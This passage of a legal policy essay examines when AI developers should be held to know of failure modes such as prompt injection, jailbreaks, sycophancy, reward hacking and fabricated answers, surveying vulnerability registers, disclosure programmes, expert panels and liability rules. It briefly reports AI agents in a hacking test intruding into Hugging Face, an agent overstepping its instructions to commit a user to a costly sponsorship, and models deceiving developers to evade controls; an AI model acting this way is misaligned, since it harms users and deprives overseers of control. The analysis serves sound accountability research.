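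But a company can also decide not to give a flaw a CVE number. OpenAI generally doesn't reserve one for problems on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. Customers have nothing to install when OpenAI fixes such a problem, so the policy makes sense for people managing updates, but it doesn't help anyone trying to establish later what OpenAI knew. Microsoft also fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, but it gave the flaw a CVE number, so the flaw's dates are public.

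### How a KEV deadline is set

Listing a flaw in a register does not set a deadline for fixing it. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on AI, one speaker pointed out that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but not whether it should be dealt with first. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) addresses this in its catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) by giving federal agencies a repair deadline for each entry.

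CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalogue, set three conditions for listing a flaw:

1. The flaw has a CVE number.
2. There is reliable evidence that attackers have used it.
3. There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor.

These conditions largely match the stages from first report to available precaution, except that they require real attacks instead of agreement among specialists. They also cover part of the Hand test, since an actual attack raises P and an existing update keeps B low.

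CISA gets its evidence from security companies, researchers and other governments, and its analysts search public reports every day. If they doubt a report, they keep a note of the flaw and list it only when better evidence arrives. Once they have that evidence, they update the catalogue within 24 hours, which is much faster than any court or standards committee.

The 2021 directive normally gave agencies two weeks to repair a flaw, or six months if the flaw was numbered before 2021. CISA gave no waivers, and an agency that could not make a repair in time had to take the equipment off its network. Even two weeks was often too long. CISA found that attackers had used fewer than 4% of all numbered flaws, but had used half of those within two days of disclosure.

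In June 2026 CISA replaced the fixed periods with a risk test. According to *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026), an agency now considers whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. The agency must repair flaws with the worst combination within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. A low-risk flaw can sometimes wait for the next major upgrade.

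Agencies have to meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026, but CISA was already setting very short ones before then. Ferris (2026), in *CISA*, reports that two flaws CISA listed on 23 October had a deadline of 26 October. English judges disagreed by more than a year about how much time to allow the knitting companies for handing out ear protectors. A regulator avoids that kind of dispute by publishing the repair period with the warning.

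Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the new timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". The law firm points out that a three-day deadline only works if a patch already exists, and that the directive has no provision for flaws without one. That gap matters little for most software, but it would prevent CISA from listing prompt injection as a general problem, since there is no patch for language models' tendency to obey text they were only supposed to read. CISA could still list the flaw in GitLab's agent if attackers used it, because GitLab has released a fix.

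### Who has to obey

CISA's directives bind federal civilian agencies, and even those agencies have faced only mild pressure to comply. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the 2021 directive did not penalise agencies that missed their deadlines.

The deadlines reach some private companies through contracts. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for government use, has made matching rules compulsory from 7 December 2026. It will revoke the certification of any service that still breaks them after 7 March 2027 (FedRAMP, 2026). A company that sells an AI assistant to the government as a certified cloud service would therefore lose those customers if it ignored the catalogue.

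AFCEA, an association for people in defence communications, quotes CISA as urging all organisations to treat its directives as best practice. Wiley Rein worries that people will misread the deadlines as a schedule for every business. The worry is reasonable, since a plaintiff would certainly quote the deadlines. But failing to follow the directive would not be negligence per se for a private firm, because the directive does not apply to it. The listing would be much better evidence of what the firm should have known than of how many days it should have taken to respond.

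The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Warns Companies to Remediate the Log4j Vulnerability*, it published a warning on 4 January 2022 to every company that used Log4j, the software containing the Log4Shell flaw, which had become public the month before. The FTC (2022) named the flaw, linked to the update that fixed it, and said that failing to find and patch the software might break the law. It cited the credit agency Equifax, which had agreed to pay $700 million after failing to patch a known flaw that exposed the data of 147 million people. It also threatened to use its "full legal authority" over Log4j or similar known flaws in future.

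In paragraph 10 of the Guess complaint, the FTC worked out after the breach what the industry had already known. By contrast, the Log4j warning put companies on notice in advance, within about a month of the news. It did not create a new legal duty, and Equifax settled without a judge deciding what care required. Still, a company that lost customers' data through Log4j that spring could hardly have claimed it didn't know about the flaw.

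The FTC could issue a similar warning about AI agents. It could tell firms not to let an assistant both read strangers' email and send messages without any check. It could not tell them to install an update that stops prompt injection, but firms can restrict an assistant's permissions without waiting for a better model.

### Why a model's behaviour fits badly

A software register works best when engineers can find a flaw in one product, replace the faulty part and confirm that the flaw is gone. Sycophancy has no faulty part to replace, because training spreads the tendency through the model's weights along with everything else the model has learned. Further training usually makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it.

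The definition of a vulnerability is another obstacle. A CVE requires a weakness that compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means that private data leaks, something gets altered, or a service stops working. A chatbot that tells a user he is right to stop taking his medication causes none of these. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) adds that problems in machine learning must meet a statistical threshold before they count. A bug in ordinary software usually recurs every time someone repeats the same steps, whereas a model may give a dangerous answer once in a hundred attempts. A researcher who tried such a prompt 50 times would have about a 60% chance of missing the failure. Someone has to decide how many attempts to make and what failure rate is too high.

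NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that assigning a CVE number to a model would rarely help, because it would only restate that all models are open to a known family of attacks. NVIDIA would make an exception for weights deliberately poisoned during training, since those are specific and traceable. Otherwise, it would assign the number to the application around the model, as with SQL injection, where the flaw is in the website and the database works as designed.

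NVIDIA is right about what the numbers are for. But its business depends on models, and its argument moves responsibility to the people who build on them. The comparison with SQL injection supports its case less than NVIDIA suggests, because people who build applications on language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Whether a model belongs in a register is also a separate question from whether its developer took enough care.

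Even if a flaw can never be completely fixed, people can grade how serious each example is. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. An entry that stayed open until jailbreaks were impossible would therefore never close. Anthropic's draft scale grades individual jailbreaks instead. Its formula sets a minimum grade. Reviewers can raise that grade, for instance when no fix is likely soon, but they cannot lower it.

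That rule limits a developer's temptation to play down its own problems, but the developer still assigns the scores used in the formula. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining the scale used to rate their own flaws, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, which is drafting a broader scoring system for AI. The writer is a founding member of that project, so he has an interest too, but the objection is fair.

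Outside comparisons avoid the problem. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the safety nonprofit FAR.AI describes running the same attacks on four leading models and finding hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. The strongest two may still be vulnerable to other attacks, since British government testers have broken every system they examined. But a plaintiff suing the maker of a weak model could point to the strong ones to show that better protection was available, much as Hand pointed to the tugs that already had radios. FAR.AI also wants to turn the comparison into a minimum standard.

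### Standards, codes and laws

NIST has named more of the five failure modes than most official bodies. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning has covered prompt injection and jailbreaks since January 2024, and its guidance on generative AI added fabricated answers, which it calls "confabulation", in July 2024. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for public comments on the security of AI agents. The request mentioned indirect prompt injection and "specification gaming", another term for reward hacking. The centre also tests particular fixes. According to Resilient Cyber, the centre independently confirmed Anthropic's figure for the classifier that blocks the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 order.

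NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it describes a danger without specifying how much protection is enough. It is therefore good evidence of when a danger became known, but poor evidence of when a mitigation became expected.

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can more easily show that they comply with the AI Act. The code calls for safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and treats harmful manipulation and loss of control as risks to the whole of society. Sycophancy and reward hacking can contribute to these risks, though a developer could reasonably say that neither category required it to test for flattery. The detailed technical standards under the AI Act were due in 2025 and are late. Standards committees work slowly because they need agreement among companies, governments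 and experts.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports give officials dated evidence that they would otherwise have to obtain through a lawsuit. But most categories of reportable incident involve actual harm, so a developer can see many worrying signs before it has to report one. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

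The federal government has so far relied on promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the voluntary agreement of September 2026 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions plans for a ten-person oversight board and protections against unintended access to systems, a description that would fit the Hugging Face intrusion.

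The companies have agreed to establish minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik on a White House announcement. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the standards are for internal controls and that the companies must hire outside auditors by 31 December.

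| Body | What it names, and since when | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | Prompt injection (2024) | None by itself |
| OWASP | Prompt injection, including jailbreaks (2023) | None by itself |
| NIST | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and fabricated answers (2024); reward hacking (2026) | Voluntary guidance |
| EU code of practice | Jailbreaks (2025) | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
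| California | Certain critical incidents, including deception of the developer (2026) | Compulsory reports |
| White House accord | Unintended access to systems (2026) | Voluntary |

The accord's deadline could matter in court even though it isn't binding. Once six leading companies have written down the minimum controls they consider necessary, a company without those controls will struggle to find an expert witness who calls their absence normal. A signatory that advertised the controls but did not use them could also face a claim for misleading its customers.

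The companies may write down only what they already do. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Lord Dyson's warning about codes weakened by lobbying applies with more force here, because the interested parties are writing the code themselves. Outside audits should help a little, but a company that meets a weak standard will still pass. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding, which would entrench whatever the companies write in January, including what they leave out.

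### Reports from outsiders

Incident lists, such as the OECD's, provide some evidence about failures. Damien Charlotin's database of invented citations is narrower but more reliable, because a judge has usually examined each case. A court could use such a database to show that a failure was frequent by a certain date. The database would be poor at detecting new failures early, because a case is added only after someone has been harmed or at least embarrassed.

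Researchers often find the failure sooner but have trouble reporting it. AI Frontiers reports that in October 2025 one of its writers, Rich Barton-Cooper, found a universal jailbreak in a model from Elon Musk's xAI. He emailed the company's safety address with redacted evidence that the model had explained how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google directs users to a thumbs-down button or a legal form, and neither has room to explain how a jailbreak works.

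OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission, even after a fix. Secrecy makes sense while the jailbreak still works, but permanent secrecy hides the date on which the developer learned of the problem and may prevent the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks involving hacking lets people report without such an agreement and publish once they have agreed the timing with the company.

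*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass reports to every affected developer. AI Frontiers would give a similar centre the power to grade each report on a public scale, set a limited period of secrecy while developers work on a fix, and publish how long the fixes took.

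Software already has a similar body in CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Since 1988 it has received reports of flaws and brought the affected companies together to fix them. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the same process. The project is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond.

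A neutral clearing house would make it much easier to date developers' knowledge of a failure mode. The public knows of Preamble's early report to OpenAI only because Preamble chose to publish it. A clearing house would have its own record of when the report arrived, whom it told and whether they replied. It could also forward the report to OpenAI's competitors, whose date of knowledge would then be much closer to OpenAI's.

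Developers have a reason to avoid written warnings about their models. AI Frontiers quotes legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence", and suggests that some companies may ignore reports for that reason. If a clearing house recorded the delivery of every report, ignoring one would no longer help, because the record would show that the company had received the warning and done nothing.

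Researchers take a risk too, because testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use. Under the safe-harbour proposals, a developer would promise not to sue or close the accounts of people who test in good faith and report what they find. Many software companies make such a promise for ordinary security research, but the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its programme. The usual objection is that criminals could claim to have been doing research, but a promise limited to people who report promptly, keep dangerous details private and avoid harming anyone should exclude most of them.

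A safe harbour for developers is harder to justify. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic opposed it, and OpenAI later withdrew its support. Protecting a company from liability because it has met some minimum requirement would encourage it to stop there. A narrower rule could keep a company's decision to investigate a report from counting as an admission, while leaving the company answerable for what it did with the results.

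### Assessors inside the laboratory

An outsider can report only what a released model does. The most important evidence in the Hugging Face case was inside OpenAI, and outside investigators could check part of it only because the company let them in for a few days. In late 2026, laboratories began hosting outside assessors for longer periods.

Such an assessor could establish better than any register what a company actually knew. An assessor who was there when an alert arrived can say who saw it and how they understood it, without relying on a complaint or the company's later account. The assessor may also recognise a pattern that staff have misclassified. OpenAI's staff, for example, treated their agents' behaviour as a security problem.

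An assessor who depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, and people who work beside a team for months tend to adopt its assumptions. The company will also want to keep trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses out of any published report. Those reasons are legitimate, but a company that can edit the report could also remove the date on which staff first noticed a failure. It could keep the technical details secret and still let assessors publish what kind of failure they saw and when they reported it. Other developers also learn nothing from an assessor's findings until somebody publishes them.

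### A panel of experts

When the evidence is public but people still dispute what it means, a government can ask a panel to decide. In January 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee reviewed thousands of existing studies and did no experiments of its own. After its report, a tobacco company had great difficulty claiming that the question was open. Congress ordered warning labels the following year.

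To guard against accusations of bias, the Surgeon General left out anyone who had already taken a public position and let the tobacco industry object to candidates before he appointed them. This would be difficult to copy for AI, because many of the people who know the most about reward hacking work or have worked for AI companies, and most independent specialists have taken public positions. A panel could still take evidence from company researchers but exclude them from the final vote.

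The smoking committee was also slow, reporting fourteen years after researchers in Britain and America published strong evidence in 1950. AI changes too fast for such a delay, but a panel on sycophancy would have far less to read and would not have to wait decades for a disease to develop. For each failure mode, a panel could say when independent researchers had confirmed it, when a workable precaution existed, and whether the answer was different for a laboratory that trains models and a small firm that uses them. The *International AI Safety Report* already reviews much of the research every year, although its 2026 glossary included neither prompt injection nor reward hacking.

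A panel would also have to choose what to leave out. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to the KEV catalogue, which is designed to be selective, between January and 27 November, against 224 in 2025. If a panel declared every odd behaviour of a language model to be a known danger, developers would face the problem Mr Justice Mustill described of picking out the important warning from a flood of print, and courts would have good reason to give each warning less weight. CISA keeps its catalogue manageable by asking for evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy. A panel on AI could ask for evidence of harm in ordinary use and at least a partial remedy, and keep a separate list of failures to watch. Developers would be expected to act on the known dangers and run their own tests for the failures on the watch list.

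## Five rules for fixing the date, tested on the cases

An expert panel could tell courts when researchers confirmed a failure mode and when a remedy existed, but courts or legislators would still have to choose which event starts the developer's duty. The five plausible candidates are the first credible public report, replication across developers, listing by an official or consensus body, the first serious harm, and the first available precaution.

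### The case for each rule

A duty that starts with the first credible public report protects the most people. Developers can begin testing at once, often while the product has few users and is still easy to change. The date is also easy to prove, because papers and blog posts are dated. European product liability law comes close to this rule, since one accessible report may be enough to defeat the development risk defence. However, developers would have to act on false alarms as well as real ones.

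Waiting for replication removes most of the false alarms. A trick that works on one model may depend on a quirk in how its developer trained that model. Once the same trick works on models from three companies, a fourth company has good reason to expect its own model to fail too, even if nobody has tested it.

An official listing is fairest to small businesses and other firms that can check a register every month but can't read every paper on language models. A listing also lets firms know the date in advance, instead of learning it from a judge years later.

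Waiting for serious harm keeps attention on dangers that hurt people. Researchers describe many failures that never injure anyone, and until one does, the probability and the loss in the Hand test are partly guesswork. The American catalogue of exploited software flaws similarly lists flaws only after someone has exploited them. But the first victim would nearly always lose the case, as the two patients did in *Roe*.

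Waiting until a precaution is available avoids blaming people for failing to do the impossible. In August 2023, even a company that knew all about jailbreaks had no filter that anyone had shown to work well. But a developer can nearly always warn users or postpone a release. Developers also do much of the research into remedies, so under this rule a company could delay its own duty by not looking for a remedy.

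### The dates they give

| | First public report | Replication across developers | Official or consensus listing | First serious harm | Available precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | September 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | None reported | 2024 (limiting an agent's tools) |
| Jailbreaks | December 2022 | July 2023 | 2023 | None established | January 2025 (classifiers) |
| Sycophancy | 2022 | October 2023 | By 2026 | April 2025 (alleged) | 2023 (tests and a narrow remedy) |
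| Reward hacking | December 2016 | 2018 | January 2026 | July 2026 | March 2025 (monitoring of reasoning) |
| Fabricated answers | By 2022 | By July 2024 | July 2024 | 2023 | Before 2022 for lawyers; disputed for developers |

Several of these entries are debatable. Fabricated answers have no obvious first report, because anyone who used an early language model could see them. The harm date for sycophancy is the date of Adam Raine's death, but a court that blamed sycophancy for the earlier death in the Character.AI case would choose an earlier date. For jailbreaks, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, recalls that state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into American government systems, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, but an attempt is not yet a serious harm. Porcaro also considers the data taken in the Hugging Face intrusion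 fairly harmless, so even July 2026 may be too early for reward hacking.

For prompt injection and jailbreaks, the first three rules give dates within about a year of one another. Anyone with an account could try the attacks, and security specialists already kept lists of such weaknesses. Under the same rules, the dates for sycophancy are more than three years apart, and those for reward hacking are more than nine years apart. Neither failure fits the software registers, and the early cases of reward hacking were mostly in games and simulations, where no official body had much reason to list them.

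The date of the first serious harm is the least predictable. Fabricated answers hurt people as soon as somebody relies on them, so harm came before the official listing. Prompt injection needs an attacker and a model with access to something valuable, and it still has no harm date four years after the first public report. A court using this rule would have to say that no developer yet owes anyone protection against prompt injection, even though it is one of the best-known weaknesses in AI.

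Precautions can become available before or after a failure mode becomes known. The remedy for invented citations existed before the danger did, while the remedy for jailbreaks arrived about 18 months after jailbreaks became accepted knowledge.

Another problem is that changing the description of the danger can move the date by more than changing the rule does. For reward hacking, December 2016 is a suitable date for the danger that an agent will exploit its scoring system, but not for the danger that it will break into another company's computers.

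### How broadly to describe the danger

Suppose a hospital uses an autonomous AI agent to schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The developer says nobody could have predicted that particular error, which arose from an odd interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data.

This example comes from *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026). Abungu thinks the developer's argument should fail at the first stage of the case, when an American judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care. At that stage, any personal injury from the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's autonomous agent would count as foreseeable, so the patient's family would not have to prove that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error.

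State courts differ on how much this would change. Oregon courts effectively presume that harm was foreseeable when they decide whether there was a duty. Iowa and Nebraska courts also presume a duty, but can set it aside for policy reasons. New York courts look closely at the facts of each case, and under that approach the family might lose before a jury heard the evidence.

Abungu's main reason is that developers chose to build unpredictable systems, so it would be unfair to let that unpredictability excuse them from liability. They could have used simpler models that people can inspect, but they preferred complex ones that perform better, and they trained them by reward instead of writing out every decision. Abungu slightly overstates the choice they had, because no simple, inspectable model can do what a large language model does. The alternative to selling an opaque product was selling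 nothing comparable, but a developer that chooses to sell one should still expect to answer for the ordinary risks of opacity.

Other scholars reach a similar conclusion through different arguments. Abungu reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would hold developers liable if they could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil would apply this test at the later stage of proximate cause. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that negligence has only ever required a foreseeable category of harm, and errors are predictable at that general level. He also argues that worries about AI often come from treating the technology as more exceptional than it is.

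Herbosch wrote mainly about businesses that use AI and assumed that current systems did specific tasks with easily identified dangers, such as a car crash or a wrong diagnosis. He accepted that more autonomous systems might cause kinds of harm that nobody could predict. His assumption about current systems already fits the leading models badly. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes them as among the most general-purpose technologies ever made, used in commercial, social, military and political life.

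On the other side, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that when a machine hurts someone, tort law has relied on how far the user controlled it and how far the maker could foresee the harm. Autonomous agents weaken both, because they take steps that neither the user nor the developer chose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* casts doubt on this argument when developers make it, since the same companies confidently predict the benefits of their products. According to *Acting with AI*, a California statute, AB 316, also limits the argument by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading its autonomy as a defence in itself.

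The harder objection to the broad reading is that it makes every failure foreseeable. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, and *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) uses much the same three headings to sort AI risks in general. If knowing about such wide categories were enough, developers would already be on notice of every failure mode researchers have yet to discover, and there would be no reason to fix a date.

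Abungu answers that the broad category should be used only to decide duty. A jury would still decide whether the developer had been careless and whether the injury was a foreseeable result, based on what a reasonable developer knew at the time. That seems a good answer, because the broad reading then gets more cases to a jury, which must still consider the date of knowledge.

*Acting with AI* accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty but argues that it cannot divide the blame when several people could have foreseen the harm. One of its examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Both he and the developer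 could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions. *Acting with AI* proposes that a court use the log of the conversation to find the point at which the agent went beyond the task its user had authorised.

Dates can also help with this division. If agents had been making unauthorised purchases for a year, the developer should probably have made this one get its user's approval before committing him to anything. If the developer had also warned the user about such purchases, the user would have to explain why he left the agent running overnight.

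A workable rule is to describe the danger in terms that somebody could have acted on. "Models behave unexpectedly" is too vague for a developer to know what to test or what precaution to take. "An agent will use this undiscovered flaw in this program" is too specific, because nobody could have predicted it. "Agents in a hacking test may attack computers outside it" is specific enough for a developer to know to isolate and watch the test, without having to guess the route. Under that description, OpenAI's date for the Hugging Face intrusion remains 27 June 2026. For sycophancy, the useful description is a chatbot that gradually comes to validate a user's suicidal thoughts, because a developer can test for that by simulating long conversations.

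### Leading laboratories and small firms

English law already gives better-informed employers an earlier date, although the judges in the knitting cases disagreed about how far that should go. The case for treating leading AI laboratories the same way is stronger than it was for a tights manufacturer. Ramakrishnan points out that expertise in the most advanced models is concentrated in the companies that build them, and that society depends on those companies to discover the risks. Outsiders cannot easily catch up by reading, because much of the evidence comes from models that only those companies can examine.

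A lenient date for small firms is a problem because a company with ten employees can release a model that hurts thousands of people. The insulation manufacturers in *Borel* had to keep up with the science whatever their size. A large laboratory might also leave its riskier products to a smaller partner if the partner had more time before it became liable.

It would be better to set the date by what a firm does than by its size. Anyone who trains or substantially alters a model for public release is doing specialist work and should have to keep up with the specialist literature, so the date of replication across developers is fair for them. A shop that adds someone else's chatbot to its website is not doing specialist work, so the date of an official listing is fairer for it, unless its supplier warned it earlier. A laboratory's own test results could still give it an earlier date than either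 of these.

Herbosch supports part of this, arguing that a deployer's duty should grow with the information it receives, which gives developers a reason to explain their products' weaknesses. But he also warns that people ignore warnings when they get too many. Mentioning a serious danger on page 90 of a technical report should not bring forward the date from which a developer's customers are expected to guard against it.

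### The effect on research and publication

If a company's own research starts its duty, the company has a reason not to do the research. Ramakrishnan gives the fullest account of this problem. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products, and lawsuits give them more. A study that finds a danger can help a plaintiff prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. Knowledge can also lead to punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

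The problem affects how companies release models as well as what they publish. Suppose a developer can either run a model on its own servers, where it keeps records of use, or publish the weights for anyone to download. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never prove which model he used. The possibility of being sued therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier form of release. Ramakrishnan notes that under negligence, the developer also has to consider that a jury might find that choice careless.

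One solution is a duty to test like the one in *Borel*, under which a developer gains nothing by leaving out reasonable tests. This works well when the right test already exists, as it did for flattery from October 2023. It is much less useful when a court has to imagine a test that nobody had designed and guess its result. A duty to test also doesn't make the developer publish its results, so other companies may learn nothing from them.

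A disclosure privilege would stop plaintiffs from using a company's published findings as evidence against it, much as American courts usually exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident. The danger is that courts would lose the best evidence of the date, such as the post in which OpenAI admitted to earlier discussions about sycophancy.

A narrower privilege would cover the published document but not the facts behind it. Adam Raine's parents could not quote the post to the jury, but they could still demand the emails in which OpenAI's staff held those discussions. The privilege should apply only to findings that a company published promptly, so that a company could not withhold a finding for a year and then protect it by posting it just before a lawsuit.

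The duty and the privilege work better together, because the duty gives companies a reason to look and the privilege makes it safer for them to say what they found. Work on corporate crime offers some support for treating diligent companies better. *Operational Agency* cites the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who argues that a corporation's liability should depend on how much it invested in monitoring and policing itself.

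Ramakrishnan suggests penalties instead of protection. A legislature could make a developer that loses a case pay extra damages if it failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or did not hire credible independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, the developer could also face penalties for omitting a safeguard that at least one comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm.

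That last proposal is in effect a sixth rule, under which the first company to adopt a precaution sets the date for everyone else. Hand would have accepted it, since he held tug owners to a standard that only one towing line had adopted for its whole fleet. But a developer could be penalized for not copying an unproven safeguard. Companies might also be reluctant to adopt a precaution first, for fear of raising the standard for themselves as well as their rivals.

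Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that independent inspectors need legal power to check what developers are doing. That is probably right, because an inspector can require a test before anyone is hurt, while a court can only ask afterwards why nobody ran it.

### Strict liability

Some scholars would avoid most of the argument about dates by holding developers liable whether or not they were careless. Porcaro compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris in unexpected directions even when everyone is careful. American law calls such activities ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous and generally holds whoever carries them out liable for the harm they cause. Porcaro would make the company that hosts a model and the person who uses it jointly liable, so a victim could recover the full amount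 from either.

Weil makes a more detailed case in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. A negligence plaintiff must identify a reasonable step the developer could have taken to prevent the injury, and Weil thinks courts do not count "don't build the system" as one. The plaintiff therefore loses if nobody yet knows how to prevent the failure. Strict liability would remove that obstacle. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, and would allow punitive damages for the risk of disasters too big for any company to pay for. He was still advocating this combination in 2026, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of his February talk there.

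The date of knowledge would still matter. An activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, so a court would have to decide when AI began to meet that test. But it would decide this once for the activity, not separately for each failure mode. Under existing law, punitive damages would also still require recklessness or malice, so the court would have to ask what the company knew. Porcaro admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and damaged property. Courts would have to extend it to cover the stolen data in the Hugging Face case.

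Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about the limits of negligence. A court can find that releasing a product was itself careless, as Pennsylvania's highest court recognised in a 2014 case about a drug that the plaintiff called too dangerous for anyone to take. A developer that released a model and then told a jury it had no way to make the model safe would risk punitive damages.

He also argues that strict liability works badly for the largest disasters. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. One catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release, especially if the riskier one is more profitable. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the company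 took reasonable care, and so save it from bankruptcy.

Instead of strict liability, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a user to kill himself. The user's family would not need an expert to explain what the developer should have done, which would help people who cannot find one willing to testify against the industry. The rule would do less for Mark Walters, because ChatGPT's users already expect some false answers, and a court might not call a false answer an obvious malfunction.

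Developers have relied less on ignorance as a defence than the theory would suggest. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer had defended a model's dangerous behaviour by calling it impossible to predict. Developers say instead that they were careful. In its answer to Adam Raine's parents in November 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health". That defence still depends on a date, because a court would have to determine what the best tests were in May 2024 and whether anyone then knew that those tests missed failures in long conversations.

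### Doubts about whether lawsuits change behaviour

The date matters less to a sceptic of liability. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme disasters, because the possible losses are so large that managers tend not to think about them. For ordinary commercial harms, it would prefer companies to agree in advance, by contract, on who pays. It also considers a compromise in which companies that followed industry best practices could not be sued. Courts would then mainly decide whether the developer had complied with the practices in force at the time, so whoever wrote those practices would in effect set the date.

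Contracts cannot help everyone. Wolf River Electric had no agreement with the developer whose system allegedly drove away its customers, and the patient in the hospital example never chose the agent. Hyperdimensional suggests that contracts could include payments to bystanders, who would still have no say in the terms.

Weil is much more optimistic. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view that lawsuits should mainly fill the gap until regulation arrives, because liability directly addresses the harm that developers impose on other people. But he accepts that his approach would work poorly if small accidents rarely came before large ones, since companies would have little experience paying for the danger.

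The sceptics have a good point about catastrophes, but their argument is weaker for everyday harms. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that litigation deters companies more by damaging their reputations than by costing them money. If so, evidence of when a company knew about a danger may matter even when the damages are small. A company can pay a settlement out of a month's revenue, but an email proving that its staff had seen the danger a year earlier will stay in the news for more than a month.

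### Early duties and later ones

Negligence law could use two dates instead of one. Developers would have a duty to investigate after the first credible public report, and a duty to mitigate once other people have confirmed the failure and a reasonable precaution exists. The initial investigation would be small, perhaps a few days of testing, so a false alarm would waste little effort.

This rule works fairly well for prompt injection. Developers would have had to try the attack on their own systems from September 2022, and to limit what their agents could do from 2024, when published tests showed how much that helped. But it leaves a gap in 2023, when companies were already connecting models to email. No defence had been properly tested, but a company that had investigated could have left out the ability to send messages. The later duty should therefore include holding back a feature, since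 a company can take that precaution from the start.

For jailbreaks, the two dates would be December 2022 and January 2025. They suit a company that runs its model on its own servers and can add a filter when one becomes available, but they are a poor fit for a developer that publishes its weights. That developer would have to meet both duties before it released the model.

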